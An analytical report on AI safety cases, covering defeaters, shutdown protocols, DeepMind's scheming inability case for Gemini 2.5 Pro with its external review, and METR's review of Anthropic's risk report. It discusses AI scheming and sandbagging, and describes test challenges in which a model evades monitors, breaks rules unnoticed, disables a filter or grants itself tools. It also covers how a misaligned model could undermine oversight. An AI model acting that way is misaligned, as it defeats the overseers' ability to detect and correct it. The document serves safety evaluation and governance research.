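The safety case starts from a template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The template is mainly an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model lacks the skill to do the harm. One subclaim is that the model would not help attackers carry out known kinds of cyberattack, even without safeguards, and the other is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

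Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template supports the second subclaim by monitoring for new attacks after release. Barrett and colleagues add hypothetical details to this part of the argument.

### Seven days to switch off a model

In their expanded version, the company can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within 7 days. This claim rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim:

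- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day.
- The company updates its safety case within 5 days of the detection.
- The company takes the AI offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false.
- Sideclaim: these activities follow one another without delay.

The times add up to exactly 7 days, so a delay of a few hours at any point could make the argument fail. A neighboring claim is that a new type of attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in 7 days. It relies on the assumption that no past attack of a new type did more damage than that in the week after its detection.

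Barrett and colleagues attach two defeaters. One, the detection doubt, is that attackers without AI have launched new kinds of attack that went unnoticed for many weeks. This challenges the evidence for the monitoring claim. It also weakens the claim about damage, because an unnoticed attack can cause losses before the week begins.

The pressure doubt is that decision-makers may not follow the shutdown protocol when others press them to keep the system online. The company has tested the protocol successfully, but a test does not put billions of dollars in revenue at risk. This doubt challenges the sideclaim that the test represented real conditions.

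Both doubts are exploratory. Even if the detection doubt is right, it shows only that other people's monitoring missed attacks, so the company's monitoring claim becomes unsupported, not false. The 7-day claim and every claim above it also become unsupported. If the developers refute the detection doubt but leave the pressure doubt open, the top claim is still unsupported.

### Which doubt to investigate first

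The order of investigation doesn't affect the final verdict, but it does affect how much work the developers waste. A serious flaw may force them to redesign the system, and their answers to smaller objections may then no longer apply. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with defeaters that challenge the reasoning, followed by those that would require the widest changes if they turned out to be right. They rank the rest by a score:

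score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort)

The probability is the chance that the objection is right. The impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developers refuted the objection. The effort is a rating from 0 to 1. A team can change the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, for example to make effort count more when staff are scarce.

To calculate the impact in their example, they use the 7-day claim in place of the top claim. They assign a confidence to each of its seven elements: three pieces of evidence, the sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. Multiplying the seven figures gives a confidence of 0.17. Refuting the detection doubt would raise one of the figures from 0.6 to 0.85, and the total to 0.25. Refuting the pressure doubt would raise another from 0.8 to 0.9, and the total to 0.20. With all the weights set to 1, the scores are:

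| | Detection doubt | Pressure doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact of refuting it | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate the detection doubt first. If that doubt is right, the developers could reduce the model's ability to invent attacks and test it again. If the pressure doubt is right, they could give an independent body oversight of shutdown decisions.

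All the inputs are hypothetical, and the example is too easy to test the formula. The detection doubt is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort, so it would come first whatever positive weights the team chose. The steps before scoring matter more. Barrett and colleagues decide that neither doubt affects a reasoning step, but the pressure doubt challenges a sideclaim, the condition under which the test supports the shutdown claim. A team that counted this as a challenge to the reasoning would investigate the pressure doubt first, without calculating a score.

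The formula also adds the probability that an objection is right to the extra confidence the developers gain only if it is wrong. An objection that is certainly true but has no impact scores 10 if its effort is 0.1, far above either doubt in the example. This does little harm if such objections are rare and quick to dismiss. Barrett and colleagues warn that the weights strongly affect the results and advise teams to try several sets. They also note that the method assumes the defeaters are independent, although a single experiment might settle several of them.

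### Can such a strict verdict guide a decision?

A frontier safety case is likely to have many open doubts. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts and estimate the probability that each of eight objections to the template was right. The instances saw one another's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. The resulting estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven objections and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. If the objections were independent, the chance that all eight are wrong would be about 1 in 3,700.

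Repeated runs gave similar figures, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. The template is also unfinished, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the objections. But the top claim's verdict will stay the same until all eight have been dealt with.

This strictness is reasonable as a condition for release. It prevents a company from deploying a model while an objection is unanswered, and it gives the company a reason to answer it. It is much less helpful for comparing two models when one has a single doubt about paperwork and the other has eight serious doubts.

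The verdict is hardest to use once a model is in service. If a reviewer raises a new objection the day after release, the top claim immediately becomes unsupported. If the company then had to switch the model off, anyone could shut it down just by raising an objection. If the company instead waited for a verdict of false, it might wait indefinitely, because showing that a subclaim is false does not make the top claim false.

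The example's shutdown protocol has this weakness, although Barrett and colleagues do not discuss it. The protocol starts when the top claim "becomes false". Under the three-verdict rules, even a confirmed attack that used the model would not start it until somebody attached an exact defeater to argue that the deployment posed an unacceptable risk. A safer protocol would specify the events that require a shutdown, such as a confirmed attack of a new type in which the model played a part.

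Using probabilities instead is also difficult. For 95% confidence in the 7-day claim, each of its seven elements would need about 99.3% confidence. With 100 elements, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for predictions about new technology and how executives will behave. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the calculations are better for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

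They recommend giving executives a diagram with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the agreement among experts and the numerical confidence. Listing the open defeaters should also help, since an executive who wants to deploy the model has to know which ones remain and who is willing to accept them.

### Doubts that developers accept

Some doubts never go away. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can survive two faults. Experience suggests this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. If the developers accept this objection as a residual risk, the three-verdict scheme marks the objection false even though nobody has disproved it.

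Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge how strange this is. Developers become confident that a system has no faults by ignoring the doubts that might reveal some. They defend the practice on the ground that the risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its cost, must be insignificant. They sort doubts into three levels:

- A significant doubt is too serious to accept, so the developers have to eliminate or reduce it.
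- A minor doubt is acceptable by itself, but many together might not be. Of one kind, they write that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100".
- Negligible doubts are acceptable even in large numbers. Depending on local policy, warnings about programming style might be an example.

They also do not let developers accept a suspected error in a reasoning step without investigation, since the consequences could be serious.

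As a further safeguard, they calculate a limit on how likely the top claim C is to be false:

P(¬C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts are about whether the subclaims guarantee the parent claim, as with the third fault. Evidential doubts are about the evidence. Interior doubts are about whether a valid step suits this particular system.

To derive the limit, they consider whether the argument is deductive, valid and sound. If it is all three, C is true. They assume that the software has already rejected invalid arguments. If the argument is not deductive or not sound, they cautiously assume that C is false. C can then be false only if at least one of the accepted doubts is right, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

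Suppose developers accept 30 doubts, each with a 0.1% chance of being right. The limit is

30 × 0.1% = 3%

If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 2.96%, almost the same as the limit. If they are all right or all wrong together, the chance is 0.1%. The limit holds in both cases, so the developers don't have to know how the doubts are related.

Each of the 30 doubts looks trivial, but together they leave a 3% chance that the top claim is false, which may not be trivial. That isn't the same as a 3% chance of disaster, because a false safety claim doesn't mean that an accident will happen. Still, a regulator who would accept any one of the doubts could reasonably find all 30 together unacceptable.

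The limit is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If each of the 30 doubts has a 1% chance of being right, rather than 0.1%, the limit is 30%. Doubts that nobody has noticed add nothing to the sum, so a careless team that finds five doubts can report 0.5%, while a thorough team working on the same system finds 30 and reports 3%. A team can therefore get a lower figure by searching less, unless outsiders search both cases equally hard.

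For frontier AI, some of the figures may be impossible to estimate. Barrett and colleagues consider developers who want to accept a small doubt about how quickly monitoring detects new attacks. These developers would have to estimate how much harm an attack might do before anybody noticed it, but the template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee such attacks. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment in this situation but provides no method for one. They suggest arguing instead that society or the system could withstand an attack and recover, which would need its own evidence. The problem of accepted doubts also arises outside templates, since Google DeepMind accepted some in its case that its models are unable to scheme.

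### When language models write the objections

Language models can now produce almost unlimited objections. Each one that somebody attaches to the case leaves the top claim unsupported until people deal with it.

An early experiment shows that a language model can find defeaters with little prompting. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Lutz and their coauthors gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it to find defeaters, without examples or any description of the system. They compared its answers with 103 defeaters from the public case for CERN's machine protection system and 20 about a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the 123, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 (about 14%).

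The model often missed objections to unstated assumptions. One claim at CERN depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, an objection the model missed. But the model found five plausible objections that the drone's analysts had missed, including that birds could attack the drone and drain its battery by forcing it to keep dodging.

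GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its misses are weak evidence about current models. The experiment also mainly measured how many known objections the model could find. The model produced redundant and far-fetched objections too, such as budget constraints, but Gohar and Lutz do not report how many.

Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, gives a better idea of the false alarms. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated objections, and eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. The main results were:

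| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Generated objections that practitioners added to their cases | about 32% |
| Generated objections that were specific about what was wrong, where and why | about 52% |
| Generated objections that were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent | about 5% |
| Objections in the user study that only people found | about 23% |
| Objections in the user study that only the model found | about 30% |

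People and the model each found objections that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both. Somebody still had to read the objections that practitioners left out. Those were not necessarily wrong, since some could have been duplicates or too vague to help.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here because they create false doubt, not false confidence, and so lead to too much caution. This is true of any single mistake, but the reviewers' work grows with the number of objections. Suppose a model writes three objections to each of 500 claims, and reviewers keep 32% of the objections. They read 1,500 objections, reject 1,020 and investigate 480. At 15 minutes each, the reading alone takes 375 hours. Tired reviewers may start rejecting good objections along with the bad ones, which would leave them with false confidence in the claims.

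The developers can't simply accept the remaining doubts, either. Accepting 480 doubts at 0.1% each would raise the upper limit on the chance that the top claim is false to 48%. The priority score offers little protection, because it ranks trivial objections highest when they are certainly true and quick to check.

Models can also review whole cases. *LLMs as Judges* collected 960 reviews of four assurance cases from four models from 2024 and 2025. The reviews were usually informative when the models had detailed instructions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, identified a claim in a drug pump's case that overinfusion had been dealt with, which had no supporting argument or evidence. But every model sometimes made things up, including references to parts of the case that did not exist.

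The models' ratings of the same cases hardly agreed, scoring from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are rough because there were only four cases, and they measure agreement on overall ratings, not on particular objections. They are still a reason not to treat one model's approval as evidence that a case is sound. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they can also write more, and more convincing, objections.

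*Defeater Cards*, from June 2026, reviews 46 papers and finds that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." To make objections easier to judge, it proposes a standard card that records what the objection challenges, why it matters, who or what raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers have responded. The paper doesn't measure how useful generated objections are or how many are false alarms.

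In one example, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The objection on the card is that badly calibrated sensors can all make the same mistake, so combining them may make the error worse. An engineer can investigate this much more easily than a remark that the sensors might fail. A team could require a model to fill in the card before anyone attaches the model's objection to the case. This would eliminate many vague objections, though a current model could easily write a plausible card for a bad objection.

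The cards also cannot prevent "defeater hacking", in which developers choose or classify objections to make a case look stronger than it is. Language models make this easier, because developers could use them to generate 200 weak objections, refute them all and present the total as proof of a thorough search. Outside reviewers should therefore run their own searches and judge the objections by their difficulty rather than their number.

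### Should a finished case show its refuted objections?

Once developers have refuted hundreds of objections, someone has to decide whether the assessors should see them. Shankar's description of an assurance argument as "a brief, not a debate" suggests leaving them out, since a lawyer's brief presents one side's reasoning and not every argument that led to it. Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They say defeaters serve a "transient purpose" and that only the positive case and any residual doubts should remain at the end. But they would let developers keep refuted objections as commentary for assessors who have the same questions.

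Viger starts from the opposite view, that assurance methods should acknowledge engineers' doubts instead of hiding them. Eliminative argumentation depends on this, because its arguments consist almost entirely of refuted objections. *Defeater Cards* also favors keeping each objection and its replies, because rejected arguments can be as informative to an auditor as accepted ones. It puts them on separate cards because diagrams with all this detail are hard to read.

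In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included defeaters. They often found partial cases that mentioned none, and ended up with six usable arguments from 10 papers. If a case mentions no defeaters, readers cannot tell whether its developers answered every objection or never looked for any.

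It makes sense to hide the developers' list of objections from assessors at first, because assessors who begin with it may check the answers on it and search no further. But if they never see the list, they can't tell whether the developers dismissed a serious objection for a poor reason, which matters more when a model has produced hundreds of objections and a tired engineer has rejected most of them. A sensible compromise is for assessors to look for problems on their own, then compare their findings with a searchable record of the old objections.

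Accepted doubts might still be right, so even the shortest brief should list every one, with the reason for accepting it and the name of the person who accepted it.

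## External review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend while hiding this from them. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues describe the review, which used Assurance 2.0, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

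### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about the deployment and use them. In outline, the argument is:

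severe harm ⊃ stealth ∧ situational awareness

¬stealth ∨ ¬situational awareness

therefore, no severe harm

The argument's premises are that a misaligned model would need both abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

To support the premise about stealth, DeepMind compares the model with an employee. It claims that humans under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. If the company oversees its AI at least as closely, and the AI is enough like a person in relevant ways, the AI would need "top human-level" stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind cites expert consensus for the premise that the AI would also need at least basic situational awareness.

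The evidence that the model lacks these abilities comes from tests, which DeepMind also describes in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In one stealth challenge, the model answers customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, as long as an overseer does not catch it. In the situational awareness challenges, the model often has to notice that a setting limits what it can do and then change it. For example, it may need to switch off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

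By DeepMind's count, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational awareness challenges. In 50 trials, it never succeeded at 8 of the situational awareness challenges. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a challenge in which it had to give itself access to more tools. It did better at stealth, succeeding about 44% of the time on a challenge called Decision Sabotage and about 35% on one called Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance. DeepMind concluded that the model was not good enough at both kinds of challenge to reach the company's warning level for undermining human control.

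### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project for three months, for a total of about four person-months across all reviewers. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid simply adopting one another's opinions. Many of the concerns in their final report had already come up in this first reading. They write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

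The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which makes some of their criticisms harsh, since a research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a numerical risk target. Other problems would matter in any paper, such as a top claim that is broader than the argument for it. The case also covered only the model's immediate successors within four months, so it had expired well before the review appeared.

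### Twenty objections, half of them DeepMind's own

Two reviewers went through the argument claim by claim. Each took one branch and then criticized the other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, and they note that DeepMind had already identified 10 of them. The table gives some examples.

| Part of the argument | Objection | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | It covers all severe harm, but the argument is only about scheming. | reviewers |
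| Severe harm requires both abilities. | One ability might be enough. | reviewers |
| An AI is comparable to an employee. | It can act faster than people and may have superhuman coding skills. | DeepMind |
| Oversight of AI is at least as strong. | Commercial pressure may weaken it. | DeepMind |
| The model lacks stealth. | The human results used for comparison are few and noisy. | DeepMind |
| The model lacks situational awareness. | The threshold for passing may be too low. | reviewers |

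The objection that one ability might be enough also explains why the reviewers disliked the "or" in DeepMind's argument. The "or" is logically correct if severe harm requires both abilities, because showing that either is missing then rules out the harm. But suppose harm requires only one of them:

severe harm ⊃ stealth ∨ situational awareness

To rule out harm, DeepMind would then have to show that the model has neither:

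¬stealth ∧ ¬situational awareness

The reviewers recommend this "and" version, which requires stronger test results but weaker assumptions about how harm happens. It still fails if a model can cause severe harm with neither ability, for instance because an employee has mistakenly given it far too much access.

The reviewers also checked the literature that DeepMind cited as expert consensus on situational awareness. They found that an essay by Ajeya Cotra supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but does not establish how much is needed. A paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues explains why awareness matters, but it also discusses failures that require none, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. These failures would be a weaker objection to DeepMind's case if its top claim covered only scheming.

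DeepMind called its own objections important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind had accepted the objections as residual risks, although it had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Without that justification, the objections remain open and the top claim is unsupported.

### What the tests support

The reviewers applied the idea behind Good's measure to the test results, but gave ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this found that it made them examine the evidence in a structured way, but the results were "not directly useful".

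| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth challenges reflect the ability needed for real scheming. | moderate |
| The model does worse on them than humans do. | moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth. | weak |
| A model that fails the awareness challenges lacks basic situational awareness. | weak |
| The model fails those challenges. | moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness. | weak |

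If only strong evidence can make a claim true, both claims about what the model lacks are unsupported.

The reviewers considered two of the five stealth challenges informative, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. They gave less weight to a challenge about strategic rule-breaking, because a model could also fail it through poor planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as humans on the remaining two, Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern. The claim "The model does worse than humans" is therefore wrong if it means on every challenge, and DeepMind would need to specify an average or some other overall measure.

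The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness, because nine of them checked whether the model would realize that it had to modify a configuration file.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose that a model without situational awareness always fails a challenge, while an aware model that tries its best fails 1% of the time. A failure then has a weight of +2 on Good's scale for the claim that the model lacks awareness. If an aware model has an even chance of hiding its ability, the weight falls to +0.3. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might sandbag, but the reviewers found that its case gave no argument for ruling this out.

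They also modelled the deployed system as 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and wrote that DeepMind had tested only the language model itself. This is a little unfair, since *Gemini 2.5* describes tests in which the model had scaffolds, extra software to help it reason and plan. But most of the awareness challenges lasted a single session, so they could not show what a model with memory might learn about its deployment over many sessions.

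### Can an accident refute a claim about oversight?

DeepMind's diagram gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short argument that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. They also searched for counter-examples. Because the claim is that humans "cannot" cause severe harm, a single counter-example would make it false.

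The paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold: a single incident with more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They described two accidents as "especially clear cases":

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
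- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike's losses exceed the threshold, but Knight Capital's are less than half of it, so Knight Capital is not a counter-example under the reviewers' definition. It still illustrates how quickly a bad change can cause damage.

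The reviewers also mention Société Générale, without details. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after its trader Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorized bets behind fictitious trades. This case is closer to scheming than either accident because Kerviel's concealment was deliberate. The reviewers say it did not involve top human-level covert behavior. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was unusually good at deceiving his employer, which would make him an example of the stealth its argument requires.

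Whether CrowdStrike refutes the claim depends on what the claim means:

| Possible meaning of the claim | How the CrowdStrike outage relates to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody under ordinary company oversight can cause a loss above $1 billion. | It is a counter-example. | false |
| Nobody under Google's oversight can cause such a loss. | It happened at another company. | unsupported |
| Nobody under ordinary oversight can cause such a loss on purpose without exceptional stealth. | It was an accident. | unsupported |
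| Nobody under ordinary oversight can significantly harm humanity. | It was probably too small. | unsupported |

The last meaning comes from another DeepMind paper, which describes severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves it to society to set the exact threshold. The claim about deliberate harm fits the argument best because DeepMind's reasoning is about sabotage.

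The outage still seriously challenges that claim. CrowdStrike's checks failed to stop an accidentally harmful update, so they might also have failed to stop the same update from a saboteur. But a saboteur has to know which change will do the damage, and Google's checks may be better than CrowdStrike's. Anyone who wants to mark the claim false should write these further steps beneath an exact defeater, where DeepMind can dispute them.

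The reviewers wrote that the accidents cast doubt on the claim about human oversight, and concluded that the need for top human-level stealth "is not established". This corresponds to "unsupported" in the three-verdict scheme.

### If the claim about oversight is false

The reviewers did not assign the three verdicts. The reconstruction below uses the literal meaning of the oversight claim, so CrowdStrike makes it false, and treats the other objections as open.

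| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. | false | CrowdStrike is a counter-example. |
| To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs top human-level stealth. | unsupported | The claim about humans is false. |
| To cause severe harm, it needs at least basic situational awareness. | unsupported | The cited sources do not establish this. |
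| It needs both. | unsupported | Neither requirement is established. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth. | unsupported | The evidence is weak. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness. | unsupported | The evidence is weak. |
| It lacks at least one of them. | unsupported | Neither of the two claims above is true. |
| It could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned. (top claim) | unsupported | Neither premise is established. |

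The verdict of false does not spread beyond the claim about humans. The CrowdStrike example removes DeepMind's reason for thinking that an AI needs exceptional stealth, but an AI might need it for another reason, such as facing much stricter checks than employees do. Refuting the top claim would require showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, if misaligned, could cause severe harm in the deployment DeepMind had in mind.

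There is some evidence that the top claim was true. According to *Gemini 2.5*, outside researchers tested an early version of the model and found that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed.

Better tests alone would not repair DeepMind's argument. Even if DeepMind proved that the model had neither ability, the top claim would stay unsupported until somebody showed that severe harm requires at least one of them.

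### Counter-cases: attacks on truth and on justification

In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby defined a countercase as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. The reviewers built three counter-cases with a more modest aim. They do not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm, only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion. Some of their material nevertheless bears on whether particular claims are true:

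| Counter-case | Attack on justification | Attack on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified use of evaluations | The tests are narrow, overlap and do not rule out sandbagging. | Two stealth challenges count weakly against the claim that the model lacks stealth. |
| Unjustified reliance on human oversight | DeepMind does not specify its oversight or show that it works. | The incidents at other companies count against the claim that humans under oversight cannot cause severe harm. |
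| Unjustified reliance on product assurance only | Test scores do not show that the company manages the model safely. | none |

The counter-case about evaluations has six sub-arguments and succeeds if any one of them holds. DeepMind could answer some of them with better tests, for example by adding awareness challenges that don't involve configuration files. Others apply to any test that only observes behavior. The reviewers argue that such tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but chooses not to act on it, and cannot demonstrate failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, the level they associate with systems that can cause severe harm. If these arguments are right, they defeat every inability case that relies only on behavioral tests. It is harder to say whether 10⁻⁹ is the right target for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because DeepMind had not described the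 deployment in enough detail.

The counter-case about oversight lists ways supervising AI differs from supervising employees. An AI can produce more work than people can realistically check, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake. Reviewers may also become tired or trust the AI too much. In DeepMind's own Decision Sabotage tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. AI systems may also help write the monitors and tests that later oversee AI, so a misaligned model could attack the oversight itself. Most of these are possible weaknesses rather than evidence that DeepMind's oversight has failed, so they leave its claims about oversight unsupported.

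In the counter-case about product assurance, the reviewers wanted evidence about how DeepMind controls changes to a model, protects its test software from tampering, governs safety decisions and trains its safety staff. The lack of evidence about model changes matters even over a few months. According to *Gemini 2.5*, DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on preview version 03-25, but its conclusion covers versions up to 06-17. The later versions may have had the same abilities, but DeepMind needed to give a reason for thinking so.

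An attack on a claim's justification can be enough to settle a deployment decision. The counter-cases leave the claim "The model could not cause severe harm" unsupported. If they are right, the claim "DeepMind's argument establishes that the model could not cause severe harm" is false. An executive who requires an adequate argument before deployment should then refuse to deploy the model, even if it is probably harmless.

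### DeepMind's position since the review

As of December 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company manages severe AI risks, covers some of the same problems, but it is not a response because it came out on April 17, ten days before the date on the review.

The September 2025 version of the framework treated its warning levels for misalignment as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The 2026 version introduces a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own high-risk internal use. These assessments may cover whether a model is inclined to misbehave as well as whether it is able to. The reviewers had noticed that DeepMind's 2025 case covered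 only ability, but they did not have time to develop the point.

If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google will accept the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This inability argument is now part of a rule for real decisions, so doubts about whether tests can establish inability matter more. The framework requires a safety case only at the higher "critical" levels, so a model could reach the level for stealth and situational awareness without Google having to write one.

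Another option is to rely less on inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) adapts DeepMind's case for an example company called RobotCorp. The adapted case relies mainly on control, meaning safeguards that limit what a model can do. The paper lists many objections that "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" but do less damage to a case based on control, and it finds strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether. Removing it would avoid the disputes about what Gemini's test failures mean, but it would also make the doubts about human oversight more important, because the case would have fewer other arguments to rely on.

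## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: a likely claim with an inadequate argument

DeepMind's reviewers attacked the company's argument without trying to show that its conclusion was wrong. A reviewer can go further and say that the conclusion is probably right. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the AI company Anthropic, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of the company's models as "low". In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, agreed that the risk was probably low but found the report's argument inadequate.

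### Anthropic's eight claims

The report covers the period up to July 15. Its argument about misalignment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos. The argument has eight main claims, which in shortened form are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed.
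2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated.
6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated.
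7. The threat modeling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four subclaims about its earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the models in question, and its alignment assessment. It rates pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" in two of these subclaims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, yet concludes in claim 3 that it is "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. In Assurance 2.0, that condition would be a sideclaim that somebody would have to defend.

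Anthropic also lists four limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each limitation is an objection to one or more of the claims, and under the three-verdict scheme it would leave those claims unsupported until Anthropic refuted it or justified accepting it as a residual risk.

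Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, and Axios reports that it raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". So Anthropic did not take its rating straight from its argument either. It seems to have treated the incidents as a sign that something might be wrong, without being able to say which claim was at fault, and retreated to a weaker conclusion, which is a reasonable response to a vague defeater.

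### METR's two judgements

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

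One of METR's reasons was that it wasn't confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This is the concern behind Good's measure. If an assessment would give a reassuring result whether or not the claim is true, the result provides almost no evidence for the claim.

Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 20% chance that a new model is severely misaligned in some hidden way. An assessment passes every well-aligned model and catches 90% of the misaligned ones. If the new model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%, which many people would call "very unlikely". But if half of the misaligned models pass because they recognize the test, the chance falls only to 11%. Reviewers would see the same passing result in both cases, so they need separate evidence about how many misaligned models the assessment would miss.

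METR's other main reason was that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker to its reviewers than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. Someone who read only that version would therefore have had too favorable a view of the claims about mitigation.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply.

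### How limited capabilities can make up for weak evidence

METR's two judgements are consistent because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong. The model must be capable of causing it, it must be misaligned, and the safeguards must fail. The chance of harm is therefore no higher than

P(capable) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

The following figures are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR uses them:

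| Reviewer's view | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the evidence | 1% | 5% | 40% | 0.02% |
| Doubts the evidence of alignment | 1% | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Gives no credit to alignment or safeguards | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
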